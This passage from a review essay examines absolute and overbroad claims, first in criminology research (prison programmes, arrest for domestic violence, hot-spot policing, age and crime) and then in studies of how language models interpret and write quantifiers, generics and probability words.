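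Martinson's own wording was sometimes broader than his summary. He discussed six studies of education and work programmes for men in prison. Three found no significant difference in reoffending, one was almost impossible to interpret, and two found an improvement. Martinson doubted that one of these two had compared similar groups, and noted that both concerned men imprisoned during or before the Second World War. He wrote that one could be "reasonably sure" that educational and vocational programmes had not worked so far. In that sentence, he made no exception for the two positive studies and treated three non-significant results as evidence of failure.

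Some apparent successes did disappear on closer inspection. One programme combined school lessons with training on IBM equipment, and 48% of its trainees reoffended within a year, compared with 66% of the control group. But the 48% covered only those who had completed the training, who may have been less likely to reoffend anyway. When Martinson counted everyone who had enrolled, the difference vanished.

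In 1979 Martinson changed his position. In *New Findings, New Views*, he wrote that some treatment programmes have an appreciable effect on recidivism and that some are harmful.

Better evidence has since become available for programmes inside prisons. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of psychological interventions in prison to reduce recidivism*, combined 29 randomised trials of psychological treatment, which they defined to include education and job training. Treatment reduced the odds of reoffending by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% interval 0.56 to 0.92). Without the trials that treated fewer than 50 people, the odds ratio was 0.87 (95% interval 0.68 to 1.11). Small trials tend to report larger effects, partly because researchers are less likely to publish small trials that find nothing.

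If 40 in 100 people would reoffend without treatment, an odds ratio of 0.72 means that about 32 would with it. The larger trials give an estimate of about 37, but the interval runs from 31 to 43, so they are compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or a slight harm. Two trials of therapeutic communities, in which prisoners take part in a shared treatment programme, had a more promising odds ratio of 0.64. Because the average effect itself is uncertain, a sentence that fits this evidence would use "may", as in "Psychological programmes in prison may reduce reoffending slightly on average, but the larger trials have not clearly shown that they do."

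### "Arrest always deters domestic violence"

The evidence for this claim began with *The Minneapolis Domestic Violence Experiment* (Sherman and Berk, 1984). Police officers carried pads of report forms in three colours, arranged in random order. When officers dealt with a minor domestic assault and the suspect was still there, they were to arrest the suspect, send the suspect away for eight hours or give advice, which could include mediation, depending on the colour of the top form. The researchers collected 314 cases and looked for further violence over the next six months.

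| Police response | Suspects who repeated the violence, from police records | Suspects who repeated the violence, from victim interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 10% | 19% |
| Advice | 19% | 37% |
| Sending the suspect away | 24% | 33% |

Arrest did best on both measures, though not every difference was statistically significant. In the police records, for example, advice did not differ significantly from either of the other responses. The interview figures come from only 161 victims, because many others had moved or did not want to talk.

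Even these favourable results contradict the claim that arrest always stops the violence, since between 10% and 19% of arrested suspects were violent again. "Always deters" could instead mean that arrest lowers every suspect's risk, even if some reoffend. The experiment can't show that, because it compared group averages.

In their conclusions, Sherman and Berk wrote that it might be premature to say that arrest is "always" best. They recommended it in "most" cases of minor domestic violence and advised states not to require it in all of them. They also warned that arrest might make some people more violent and that the experiment had too few suspects of each kind to tell. Yet on the previous page they had written that arrest had the strongest effect "regardless of" a suspect's race, employment, education or criminal record, which rules out exceptions among the same groups that were too small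 to test.

The experiment had a large influence on policy. *The Impact of Research on Legal Policy*, by Sherman and Cohn, reports a survey of police departments in 117 US cities, in which more than a third of respondents said the experiment had influenced their policy. By 1992 about fifteen states had passed laws requiring arrest for minor domestic violence. These laws are rules, but many of their supporters believed the empirical claim that arrest deters.

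Sherman then tested that belief in Milwaukee, in one of five experiments the US government funded to check the Minneapolis result. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Study of Domestic Violence Finds Mandatory Arrests Backfire*, 2% of victims faced further violence immediately after being reunited with an arrested suspect, compared with 7% immediately after the police left without an arrest. Sixty days later there was no difference in risk. After a year, arrest had reduced domestic violence by 16% among employed suspects but increased it by 44% among unemployed ones.

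Sherman, Schmidt and colleagues (1992) concluded in *The Variable Effects of Arrest on Criminal Careers* that nobody could still assume that punishment "always deters, or at least never backfires". An average cannot prove this assumption, but it can refute it. If arrest really raises the average rate of violence among unemployed suspects, it must raise the rate for at least one of them.

The Milwaukee result does not settle the matter, because results differed between cities. An early review of Minneapolis and the five later experiments found that arrest reduced repeat violence in three cities and increased it in the other three. The researchers had used different measures and admitted different kinds of cases, so Maxwell, Garner and Fagan (2001), in *The Effects of Arrest on Intimate Partner Violence*, reanalysed the records of the five later experiments using the same definitions. From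 interviews with victims, they estimated that 36% of suspects in the arrest group reoffended, against 48% of the others. Police records showed reductions of only 4% to 10%, none statistically significant.

Maxwell and colleagues followed suspects for up to three years and found no point at which arrested suspects as a whole were more likely to reoffend. This contradicts the long-term increase among Milwaukee's suspects in general, but an overall average could still hide an increase in some groups. They also found that about 8% of the interviewed victims reported more than 82% of the roughly 9,000 new incidents, while most victims reported none. Most suspects therefore had no recorded relapse whatever the police did, and a few violent men had a large effect on the total.

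More recent research is no clearer. *Outcomes Associated with Arrest for Domestic Violence* (2024) reviewed 34 US studies and found that arrest does not consistently reduce repeat violence. The result seemed to depend on what arrest was compared with and on the proportion of Black victims in the sample. The review is broader than the reanalysis by Maxwell and colleagues, but its studies did not have to assign arrests at random, so it is harder to separate the effect of an arrest from the reasons for making it.

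A fair statement would be that in US studies, arrest has sometimes reduced repeat domestic violence on average, but not consistently, and that it may make some offenders more violent. Saying that arrest doesn't work would be as hard to defend as saying that it always works.

### "Hot-spot policing only moves crime elsewhere"

Crime is concentrated in a few places, such as particular street corners, and police often send extra patrols to these hot spots. Critics object that the patrols only move crime somewhere else. The word "only" makes this claim absolute, because it implies that every crime the police prevent at a hot spot happens in another place.

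Suppose extra patrols cut crimes at a hot spot from 100 to 80. If the patrols only moved crime, there should be 20 more crimes elsewhere. An increase of five would mean that five crimes had moved and the patrols had prevented the other 15. A decrease in the surrounding streets would suggest that the patrols had reduced crime there too, perhaps because offenders did not know exactly which streets were patrolled.

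In a 2019 systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, Braga and colleagues found 65 studies containing 78 tests of hot-spot policing. Researchers reported noteworthy reductions in crime in 62 of the tests. When they also measured crime in the surrounding area, the benefits were more likely to spread there than crime was to move there.

These results contradict the claim that hot-spot policing only moves crime, but they don't show that crime never moves. Researchers usually check the nearest streets, so they could miss offenders who travel across the city or switch to another crime. The evidence supports a sentence such as "Hot-spot policing usually reduces crime at the hot spot, and nearby areas more often benefit than suffer."

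### "The age pattern of offending is the same everywhere"

In many countries, offending rises steeply in adolescence, peaks in the late teens or soon after, and then declines. In *Age and the Explanation of Crime* (1983), the criminologists Travis Hirschi and Michael Gottfredson argued that this pattern holds across social and cultural conditions, and concluded that differences in social conditions could not explain it.

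One country with a clearly different pattern is enough to refute this claim. Steffensmeier, Zhong and Lu (2017) found that arrests in Taiwan peaked at older ages than in the United States and were spread more evenly across adulthood. Arrest figures are an imperfect measure of who offends because they also depend on whom the police choose to arrest, but much of the evidence for the universal pattern has the same problem.

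Taiwan is an exception if "the same" means a sharp peak in the late teens, but not if it means only that offending rises in youth and falls later in life. Someone could therefore defend the absolute claim by making the pattern vaguer, but the claim would then predict much less. A more informative sentence would be: "Offending usually peaks in adolescence or early adulthood and then declines, but the age of the peak and the speed of the decline differ between countries."

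### What is known about models

No published study appears to have counted absolutes in models' answers about crime. Smith, Shute and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Criminal Justice System*, describe uses that include summarising arrest reports and supporting legal research. They list bias and invented information among the risks, and find little evidence for or against the promised benefits of these products.

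The closest evidence about social behaviour comes from business research. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses was true or false and compared its answers with the published results. The hypotheses came from 127 articles published in marketing and management journals since 2021. They repeated each prompt ten times, first in 2024 with GPT-3.5 and again in 2025 with GPT-5 mini. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes these as free, commonly available tools, and stronger models were already on sale.

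| | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all hypotheses | 76.5% | 80% |
| Correct answers, unsupported hypotheses | 13.6% | 16.4% |
| Hypotheses judged correctly all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses judged wrongly all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The overall accuracy of 80% looks respectable only because most of the hypotheses had support. The other figures make it possible to work out roughly how many. Let s be the share of hypotheses with support and a the share of those that GPT-5 mini judged correctly:

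0.80 = s × a + (1 − s) × 0.164

Since a cannot be more than 1, s must be at least 0.76. Answering "true" every time would therefore have been right for at least 76% of the hypotheses. In a set with equal numbers of supported and unsupported hypotheses, GPT-5 mini would have scored at most about 58% if its accuracy on each kind had stayed the same.

Cicek and colleagues adjust the 80% accuracy for chance and get 60% by assuming that a guess has a 50% chance of being right. That assumption overstates the performance of a model that nearly always answers "true" when most of the hypotheses are true. Cohen's kappa, calculated from how often the model gave each answer, would be at most about 0.23.

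The bias towards "true" is somewhat reasonable. Journals publish more hypotheses that succeed than hypotheses that fail, so a model with no other information should expect success. A non-significant result also doesn't prove a hypothesis false, and Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that some of the published results may be wrong. But the model still isn't useful for spotting the hypotheses that failed, which is presumably why a manager would ask it.

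GPT-5 mini was more consistent than its error rate suggests. It gave the same answer all ten times for 86.8% of the hypotheses and mixed answers for the other 13.2%, or about 95 of them. Cicek and colleagues emphasise that it gave at least one wrong answer for more than a quarter of the hypotheses, but for about half of these it was wrong all ten times. They advise managers to ask a question several times and compare the answers, which would expose the 95 or so hypotheses with mixed answers but not the 100 or so that the model got wrong every time.

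Some of the study's hypotheses come closer to the question of scope because they were about moderation, meaning that they specified when or for whom an effect would be stronger or weaker. GPT-5 mini and GPT-3.5 both did worst on these. Average scores out of ten were 7.35 for moderation, 8.17 for simple effects and 9.29 for mediation, in which one thing affects another through a third. Cicek and colleagues take this as evidence that the models struggle with conditions and context. A simpler possible explanation is that fewer of the moderation hypotheses had support. A model that said "true" to almost everything would then score lowest on them even if they were no harder for it.

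Also, a model that answers "true" is endorsing a generic claim, not an absolute one. A typical question, which the paper offers as an example for managers, is "Does emotional advertising increase purchase intent?" The prompt did not let the model answer "usually" or "only for some customers". The paper does mention an explicit absolute, that price promotions increase sales "among all customers", but as an example of a claim managers should question, not as model output. The study measures how readily a model accepts that an effect exists, and a model must do this before it can overstate how many people the effect applies to.

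### Simulated experiments

Some researchers use models in place of the people in an experiment. They give the model the instructions that participants received, collect many answers and analyse them as if they came from different people. Comparing the answers with the original results shows whether the model produces effects that people did not.

In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 154 published psychology experiments using GPT-4 in place of the human participants. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects. But where the original researchers had found no significant effect, GPT-4 produced one 71.6% of the time. Some of the original null results may have been mistakes, since small experiments often miss real effects, but that probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

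A lack of variety in the simulated answers could explain some of it. Suppose two groups of 50 people rate a product on a seven-point scale, and their averages differ by 0.2. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the difference is:

1.5 × √(2/50) = 0.3

The difference of 0.2 is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. If a model produces the same averages but its ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.4, the standard error falls to 0.08. The difference is then 2.5 standard errors and counts as significant.

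A model's answers can vary very little. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, ran 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5. They could not analyse six of the studies as planned because the model gave the same answer every time or almost every time, including to questions about politics and morality on which people disagree. Newer models' answers may vary more, especially if researchers ask them to answer as people with different backgrounds.

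Uniform answers matter because they remove the exceptions from the data. If 70 of 100 people choose the safer of two bets, the researcher can report that most people do. If all 100 simulated participants choose it, the data seem to support "people always choose the safer bet". But the researcher would be the one writing "always", and the model might well answer "most people" if asked directly. A false effect is even less like an absolute claim, because a significant difference between two groups is only a tendency. These experiments can show that a model would be poor evidence of how many exceptions there are, but they don't measure how often it denies that there are any.

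The same problem arises with claims about social groups. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) asked models to answer questions as members of demographic groups and compared their answers with those of real members. The models' answers varied less and often resembled what outsiders imagined the group would say. A reader who saw only the simulated answers could conclude that everyone in the group thinks alike, even if no answer contained the word "all".

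## How do models interpret quantifiers and unquantified generalisations?

A model that could not tell "all patients" from "most patients" would have no basis for choosing between them when it reports evidence. Researchers test this by asking models what a sentence implies, or by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to different wordings. Some recent models distinguish "all", "some" and generics (generalisations with no quantifier) much as people do. But models have used "most" differently from people, and two leading chatbots rated generics about research as broader than human readers did.

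### "All", "most" and "some"

Early studies found weaknesses in how models interpret generics and quantifiers. *Generic Overgeneralization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Ralethe and Buys, 2022) found that models inferred universal claims from generics such as "ducks lay eggs". People do this too, and may agree that "all ducks lay eggs" although male ducks do not. *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Gupta, 2023) reported inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2024) also found that models overgeneralised from generics, and that they sometimes reasoned poorly about exceptions. *Quantifying Generalizations* (Collacciani and Rambelli, 2024) concluded that models were not strongly sensitive to quantifiers.

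A more recent experiment copies one that psychologists ran on children. Children aged four and over, like adults, are most willing to believe that a particular bear has a new property if they hear that all bears have it, less willing if they hear that "bears" have it, and least willing if they hear that some bears do. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) tests whether models that take both pictures and text show the same order. The researchers started with ten models and first checked that each could recognise the objects in the pictures and answer simple questions about "all" and "some".

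Only two of the ten models, the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, answered nearly all the quantifier questions correctly. In the text version, a model might read that 20 blocks are on a table and 20 of them are red, and then have to say whether all the blocks are red. Many models answered "no" to such questions, scoring at or below chance. The same models did well when "no" was the right answer, so they probably tended to answer "no" to any question about "all". They would have scored highly on a test made up only of false "all" statements.

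The two successful models then answered questions about invented properties of 100 kinds of animals and objects. For example, they were told that "all bears", "some bears" or just "bears" have "the T9 hormone", then asked whether a particular bear has it. Both models were most likely to say "yes" after "all", less likely after the generic ("bears") and least likely after "some", with or without a picture. Padmanabhan and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations of the sentences. In the middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter version, "every bear" lay close to "all bears", and "certain bears" lay close to "some bears", so the model was not grouping sentences only by how they looked.

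These two models evidently do not treat a generic as an "all" statement. But the researchers chose them because both had passed the earlier tests, so their success is weak evidence about the other eight. The order also doesn't show how many exceptions a model would allow to a generic.

"Most" is harder to test because people disagree about how large a share it requires. In *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people and five models pictures of black squares and white circles. Each had to complete a sentence about the squares with "a few", "some", "many" or "most", and estimate what percentage of the objects were squares. The study covered six languages, with 40 people for each.

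People's use of "most" peaked when they thought that 91% to 100% of the objects were squares. For the two models trained to reason step by step, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, it peaked somewhere between 51% and 70%. Both models estimated the percentages well, so bad counting doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4o used "most" at almost every percentage, including some below 50% by its own estimate, where the word is false.

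The reasoning models may have been using "most" for any majority, as logicians define it. People may have saved it for larger shares partly because the list offered nothing stronger, such as "almost all". The mismatch could still mislead readers. If a model writes "most patients improved" because 55% did, a reader may imagine that nine in ten did. All five models are now old, and models may describe trials differently from pictures.

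### Is there a quantifier hidden in a generic?

Many linguists think that generics contain an unpronounced quantifier. *MGen* (2025) describes this as the standard view, on which the quantifier works like "usually" or "always". If the view is right, it should be possible to find out which explicit quantifier is closest in meaning.

Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, tried to do this with surprisal, a measure of how improbable a model finds a piece of text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The less probable the token that actually comes next, the higher its surprisal. The researchers put "all", "most" and "some" in front of the same generic and averaged the surprisal over the n tokens that name the property:

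surprisal = −(1/n) × sum of log(probability of each token)

Here is how the method works for "tigers have stripes", with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Wording | Probability of "stripes" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| All tigers have stripes | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Most tigers have stripes | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Some tigers have stripes | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The method selects the quantifier with the lowest surprisal, which is "all". Collacciani and Rambelli had earlier used surprisal too and found little sensitivity to quantifiers. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues also found little sensitivity when they measured whole sentences, but they got a clear result when they measured only the words for the property.

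The researchers applied the method to ConGen, their collection of 2,873 sentences from web pages and Reddit, each with the text that came before it. Of these, 970 are generics and the rest have an explicit "all", "most" or "some". When the researchers removed these quantifiers, the method most often chose the original one. For the generics, three Mistral models chose "all" and "most" about 40% of the time each and "some" about 18%. The generics matched with "some" were mostly unremarkable sentences such as "Plastics bind heavy metals", rather than the striking claims about sharks and mosquitoes that philosophers often discuss.

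The models had to choose one of three words, and their choice reflects which words tend to follow "all" in ordinary text, so the 40% for "all" does not mean that 40% of generics are absolutes. Some of the matches are reasonable, such as "Omnivores eat both plants and animals", which is true by definition. The researchers suspect that some others come from the human habit of saying "all" where "most" would be correct, but they would need more detailed labels to check.

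The results for social groups are more worrying. The method usually chose "all" for negative stereotypes and "most" for positive ones. When stereotypes were reworded to begin with "people who are" and the group's name, "some" became the most common choice for real groups, but "all" remained the most common for invented groups, such as the "craguils", who were said to be murderers. A version of the model trained to follow instructions chose "all" less often for real groups, but did not reliably do so for invented ones.

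The four researchers behind ConGen and a fifth colleague have since argued against the idea of a hidden quantifier in *Generics are not quantificational* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues, 2026). They again used model probabilities, comparing thousands of natural generics with quantified sentences. The probabilities reflected many known facts about what quantifiers mean. They also showed that generics behave differently from their quantified counterparts, and the researchers conclude that generics do not encode information about quantities.

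In the ConGen study, when the models saw roughly one preceding sentence, the method became about 20% better at recognising that a sentence should have no quantifier, but improved much less for sentences with "all", "most" or "some". Generics seem to depend on the surrounding text more than quantified sentences do.

This evidence is about how people use sentences, and differences in use don't always come from differences in meaning. "Physician" and "doctor", for example, appear in different kinds of text although they mean much the same. A defender of the silent quantifier could say that writers leave it unspoken for reasons of style, and that the models have learned to do the same. But both sides can agree that the 40%, 40% and 18% show which explicit word fits a generic best, and that the writer of the generic did not claim "all".

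### Which generics models accept

Another way to study interpretation is to ask whether a generic sounds acceptable and look for what drives the answer. Ryu, Yang and Park did this with people in 2022. For generics that describe a feature, such as "ducks lay eggs", they arrived at this formula:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

A is how acceptable people find the sentence, from −3 (definitely reject) to +3 (definitely accept). P is the prevalence they expect, from 0 to 100, which for ducks is how likely a given duck is to lay eggs. C is cue validity, or how well the property identifies the group. For ducks, the researchers asked how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck, from −3 (very unlikely) to +3 (very likely).

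Take a property that is rare but distinctive, with P at 5 and C at 2.5:

A = −1.81 + (0.04 × 5) + (1.16 × 2.5) − (0.01 × 5 × 2.5) = 1.2 approximately

People should accept the generic even though only one in twenty members of the group has the property. The same calculation for other properties shows how the two factors interact.

| Property | P | C | Predicted acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but distinctive | 5 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
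| Rare and not distinctive | 5 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Common but not distinctive | 90 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Common and distinctive | 90 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The last term of the formula makes being distinctive add 2.8 points when the property is rare but only about 0.7 when it is common. Ryu and colleagues asked about everyday categories such as ducks and cars, so applying the rule to medicines is a guess. If it held there, people might accept "the drug helps patients" when the drug helps one patient in twenty, as long as hardly anything else helps.

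*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models follow the same rule. Six had 7 to 9 billion parameters, four were larger, and two were reasoning models. Each model rated the acceptability, prevalence and cue validity of the 84 generics from the human study and 732 from ConGen.

The models broadly followed the human pattern, though less clearly. The researchers made 48 estimates of the formula's last term, four for each model. The term is negative for people, and 43 of the estimates were also negative, though only 14 of those were statistically significant. No estimate was significantly positive. Prevalence and cue validity together explained 55% of the variation in people's ratings of feature-describing generics, but between 3% and 42% of the variation in each model's ratings. Some of that gap is due to noise, because the human figures are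 averages over many people, while each model gave one whole number per question.

The researchers therefore looked at other factors, including whether a property is characteristic of a group or just common in it. Most Canadians are right-handed, but people reject "Canadians are right-handed", and so did most of the larger models. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan had tested older models on this distinction in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (2026, first presented in 2024). People agree that aeroplanes have wings because they are aeroplanes, but are much less willing to say that aeroplanes have passengers because they are aeroplanes. Once Hu and colleagues allowed for prevalence, six early models and GPT-3.5 barely separated the two kinds of property, but GPT-4 clearly did. All twelve models that Abassy and colleagues tested, including the small ones, rated properties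 like having wings as more characteristic than properties like having passengers.

Danger made almost no difference to whether the models accepted a generalisation. They identified carrying malaria as alarming but did not use this as a reason to accept "mosquitoes carry malaria". The students in Hermans and colleagues' study, described earlier, also gave danger very little weight when they had prevalence figures.

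To find factors that psychologists might have missed, the researchers asked the six small models to explain their reasoning before rating each sentence. Explanations that ended in acceptance tended to contain words such as "correct" and "fact", while those that ended in rejection tended to contain "incorrect", "generalization" and "implies all". The last phrase suggests that these models sometimes read a generic as an absolute and rejected it as too strong.

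The researchers then asked all twelve models how factually accurate each generic was, and whether it claimed more than was warranted. Judged accuracy became the strongest predictor of acceptability in almost every model, and adding it often doubled the share of variation explained on the ConGen sentences. It predicts acceptability so well partly because it reflects the other factors. A model is more likely to judge a generic accurate, and therefore accept it, if most members of the group have the property or if the property is characteristic of the group.

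An experiment on the six small models supports this. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers called hidden states. The researchers found the direction in which these numbers shifted when a model judged a statement more accurate, then pushed them that way while the model read a question about acceptability. A standard push raised the acceptability rating by 0.6 to 2.5 points, depending on the model, while an equal push in a random direction changed it by about 0.1 at most. Pushing towards "claims too much" lowered the rating, so the pushes were not just making the models choose higher numbers.

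Accuracy might rank highest simply because "How acceptable is this sentence?" and "How factually accurate is this statement?" are such similar questions that a model could treat them as nearly the same. Models didn't treat them as identical, since they rejected up to a quarter of the statements they judged accurate. But nobody appears to have asked people the accuracy question about these sentences, so the study can't show that models rely on accuracy more than people do.

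### How laypeople, experts and chatbots read research findings

*Generics in science communication* tested how people and language models interpret 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." The participants were 192 laypeople and 240 experts, most of them psychologists or biomedical researchers. The researchers also collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, starting a new chat every time. Each respondent saw a third of the conclusions as generics, a third in the past tense and a third with a hedge, and rated on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was.

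Overall, participants rated generics as applying more widely than past-tense conclusions (by 0.36 points) and hedged ones (by 0.30). Ratings also differed between groups. The table shows how far each group's ratings of scope were from those of laypeople who read the same kind of sentence.

| Group | Generic | Past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.72 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.81 |
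| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.81 |

Readers may therefore apply a sentence like "people overestimate how much gossiping encourages listeners' self-disclosure" more widely than the psychologist who wrote it expects. The past tense doesn't solve the problem, because the gap between psychologists and laypeople was more than twice as large for past-tense sentences. The two models were further from the psychologists than laypeople were, and the past tense widened that gap as well. The study of model summaries described earlier treated a change from past to present tense as a sign of broadening, but the two tenses may differ less in scope to these models than to a scientist.

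Psychologists' ratings fell further than laypeople's when a generic became a past-tense or hedged sentence. This suggests that the psychologists were not reading generics as if they contained an unspoken "in this study", since adding a real qualification should then have changed their ratings very little. The researchers conclude that experts notice the breadth of a generic and distrust it. Experts in other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople in how they rated generics, so the caution seems to come from knowing the field rather than having an advanced degree. But the researchers did not ask whether participants already knew the findings, and an expert who has seen a result fail to replicate would have good reason to give it a low rating.

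The models also rated the generics as more credible than laypeople did, by 1.05 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.69 for DeepSeek. These higher ratings are not necessarily wrong. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by referring to related research, and there is plenty of it on statins. The study had no correct answers to compare the ratings with, so it doesn't show whether the models or the laypeople were closer to the evidence.

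At the end, participants chose the best way to report a statistically significant result of medium size. These are the choices of the people who had an opinion and of the two models.

| Wording | People | ChatGPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XYZ is an effective treatment | 6% | 52% | 4% |
| This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment | 64% | 48% | 56% |
| XYZ was an effective treatment | 16% | 0% | 40% |
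| XYZ might be an effective treatment | 12% | 0% | 0% |

A few people chose more than one wording. Many people who explained their choice found the bare generic overconfident. ChatGPT-5 often favoured it as confident and direct, and wrote in one response that hedging "can dilute the message". None of the options contained "all" or "always", so this is a preference for a generic rather than an absolute. None contained "most patients" either, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT-5 would have preferred a sentence with a suitable quantifier.

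### What number is "unlikely"?

Words for probability raise a similar problem, though they describe how likely something is rather than how many cases a claim covers. The earlier study by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave models numbers and asked for words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) mainly did the reverse. They asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

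On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people. They matched people almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the other expressions higher probabilities. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, while the models' add up to about 96%. If a model uses "unlikely" for a 20% chance of side effects, a patient who takes the word to mean 15% will feel safer than the model's estimate justifies. The models' probabilities may be especially inflated for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence is weak.

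The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The human average is misleading because people split into two groups, one placing "possible" near zero and the other, like the models, near 50. A doctor or chatbot that calls a complication "possible" will alarm some patients and reassure others, whatever probability is meant.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied the words models use to express uncertainty about their own answers. They collected the numbers people assign to 115 expressions of uncertainty, with an average of 336 ratings each, and used them to interpret answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, answers that a person would read as more certain were more likely to be correct. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics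 problems, where the words were a worse guide than chance. Duan and colleagues conclude that models often attach much less uncertainty to "possible" than people do, which fits the higher number Petridis and colleagues found.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model's answers were consistent. They gave a model a number, asked for a word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original on average. Llama 3 8B had an average error of 28 points, which is worse than the 25 points it would have had by always answering "50". Larger models in the same family were generally more consistent. Asking a model to explain its number usually made its answers steadier, but GPT-5.4 nano once gave 90% for "impossible" when asked to explain its answer.

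### From interpreting to writing

A model's interpretation of a sentence is only indirect evidence of what it would write. DeepSeek-V3.1 interpreted generics as applying more widely than ChatGPT-5 did, but it chose the bare generic as the best wording far less often. Survey preferences may not predict a model's writing well either, since an earlier version of DeepSeek often generalised in the 2025 summary study.

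Different ways of measuring interpretation can also give different results for the same model. Abassy and colleagues asked their six small models for ratings and also measured the probability each model assigned to each generic. The probabilities matched human judgements less well than the ratings did, probably because a sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are.

Interpretation tests can help rule out explanations for a model's unsupported use of "all". If a model is told that 12 of 20 blocks are red and reliably answers "no" when asked whether all of them are red, then an unsupported "all" in its other answers probably doesn't come from misinterpreting the word. It might come from a mistake about the evidence or a habit of style. The tests described here can't distinguish these causes, because none of them measured how often a model wrote "all", "always" or "never"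 when given research evidence.

The round trip from number to word and back could be adapted to do this. A researcher could tell a model that 62 of 100 patients improved, ask for a one-sentence summary, and show that summary to the same model in a new chat with the question "What percentage of patients improved?" If the model wrote "patients improved" and then answered 95%, the summary would have failed to convey, even to the model that wrote it, that many patients did not improve. If it answered 60%, the summary would have conveyed roughly the right proportion to the model, but a human reader might still take it to mean nearly everyone, so the researcher would need to ask people the same question.

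## Do overbroad claims come from the training text or from later training?

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The result is called a base model. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Most add preference training, in which the model learns to give answers that human raters would score highly. Because raters are slow, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their scores.

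Models could learn to write overbroad claims by imitating their training text, or because raters reward such claims. Both explanations have some support for generics and a confident tone, but neither explains well why a model would write "always" or "never".

### Generics and absolutes in the training text

Generics, general claims such as "Car seats save lives" that have no quantifier, are far more common than absolutes in the text that models learn from. *MGen* searched 23% of Zyda, a public collection of pretraining text, for generics and for claims with any of eleven quantifiers.

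| Type of claim | Sentences found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3,183,293 | 76.8% |
| With a quantifier that allows exceptions, such as "most" or "usually" | 876,594 | 21.1% |
| With "all" or "no" | 86,873 | 2.1% |

A model that reproduced these proportions would write about 37 generics for every sentence with "all" or "no". The true share of absolutes is probably higher, because the researchers did not count "always", "never" or "every" and looked only for a few grammatical patterns. Apart from words like "the", "people" was the most common word in the generics, but it was not among the 50 most common words in a sample of the source documents. Writers seem to use generics especially often to make claims about people.

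Research papers contain many generics too. In *How scientists communicate* (2020), DeJesus describes a study of 1,149 articles from leading psychology journals. The researchers looked for generics about each article's results in its title, abstract and any short list of highlights. DeJesus writes that 79% of the articles had at least one, though other accounts of the study give 89%. Generics made up 16% of the sentences in abstracts and 40% of those in highlights. A model that has learned how people condense research may therefore write more generics when someone asks for a short summary.

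*Hasty Generalizations and Generics in Medical Research* (Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee) examined 533 studies published in four leading medical journals in 2022 and 2023. It found generics about the results in 46% of the articles, ranging from 12% in *JAMA* to 77% in *The Lancet*. The American Medical Association, which publishes *JAMA*, tells authors to limit conclusions to the population that the sample represents, which may explain part of the gap. If so, what a model learns by imitation depends on which journals are in its training text.

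Larger samples did not explain the broader claims in either field. The psychologists found no association between sample size and the use of generics, and Peters and colleagues found no evidence that articles with generics had larger or more nationally diverse samples. Only about 10% of the medical articles that generalised beyond a specific national population included reasons why the results might apply elsewhere.

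Neither study counted absolutes, but some of the medical examples contain them. One article described its trial as "generalizable for all adults aged 30 years or older with COVID-19". Another supported a drug for heart failure "regardless of" whether patients had type 2 diabetes. In the summary study described earlier, ChatGPT-4o also used "regardless of" when it broadened an abstract about diabetes. It could have learned the phrase from papers like these.

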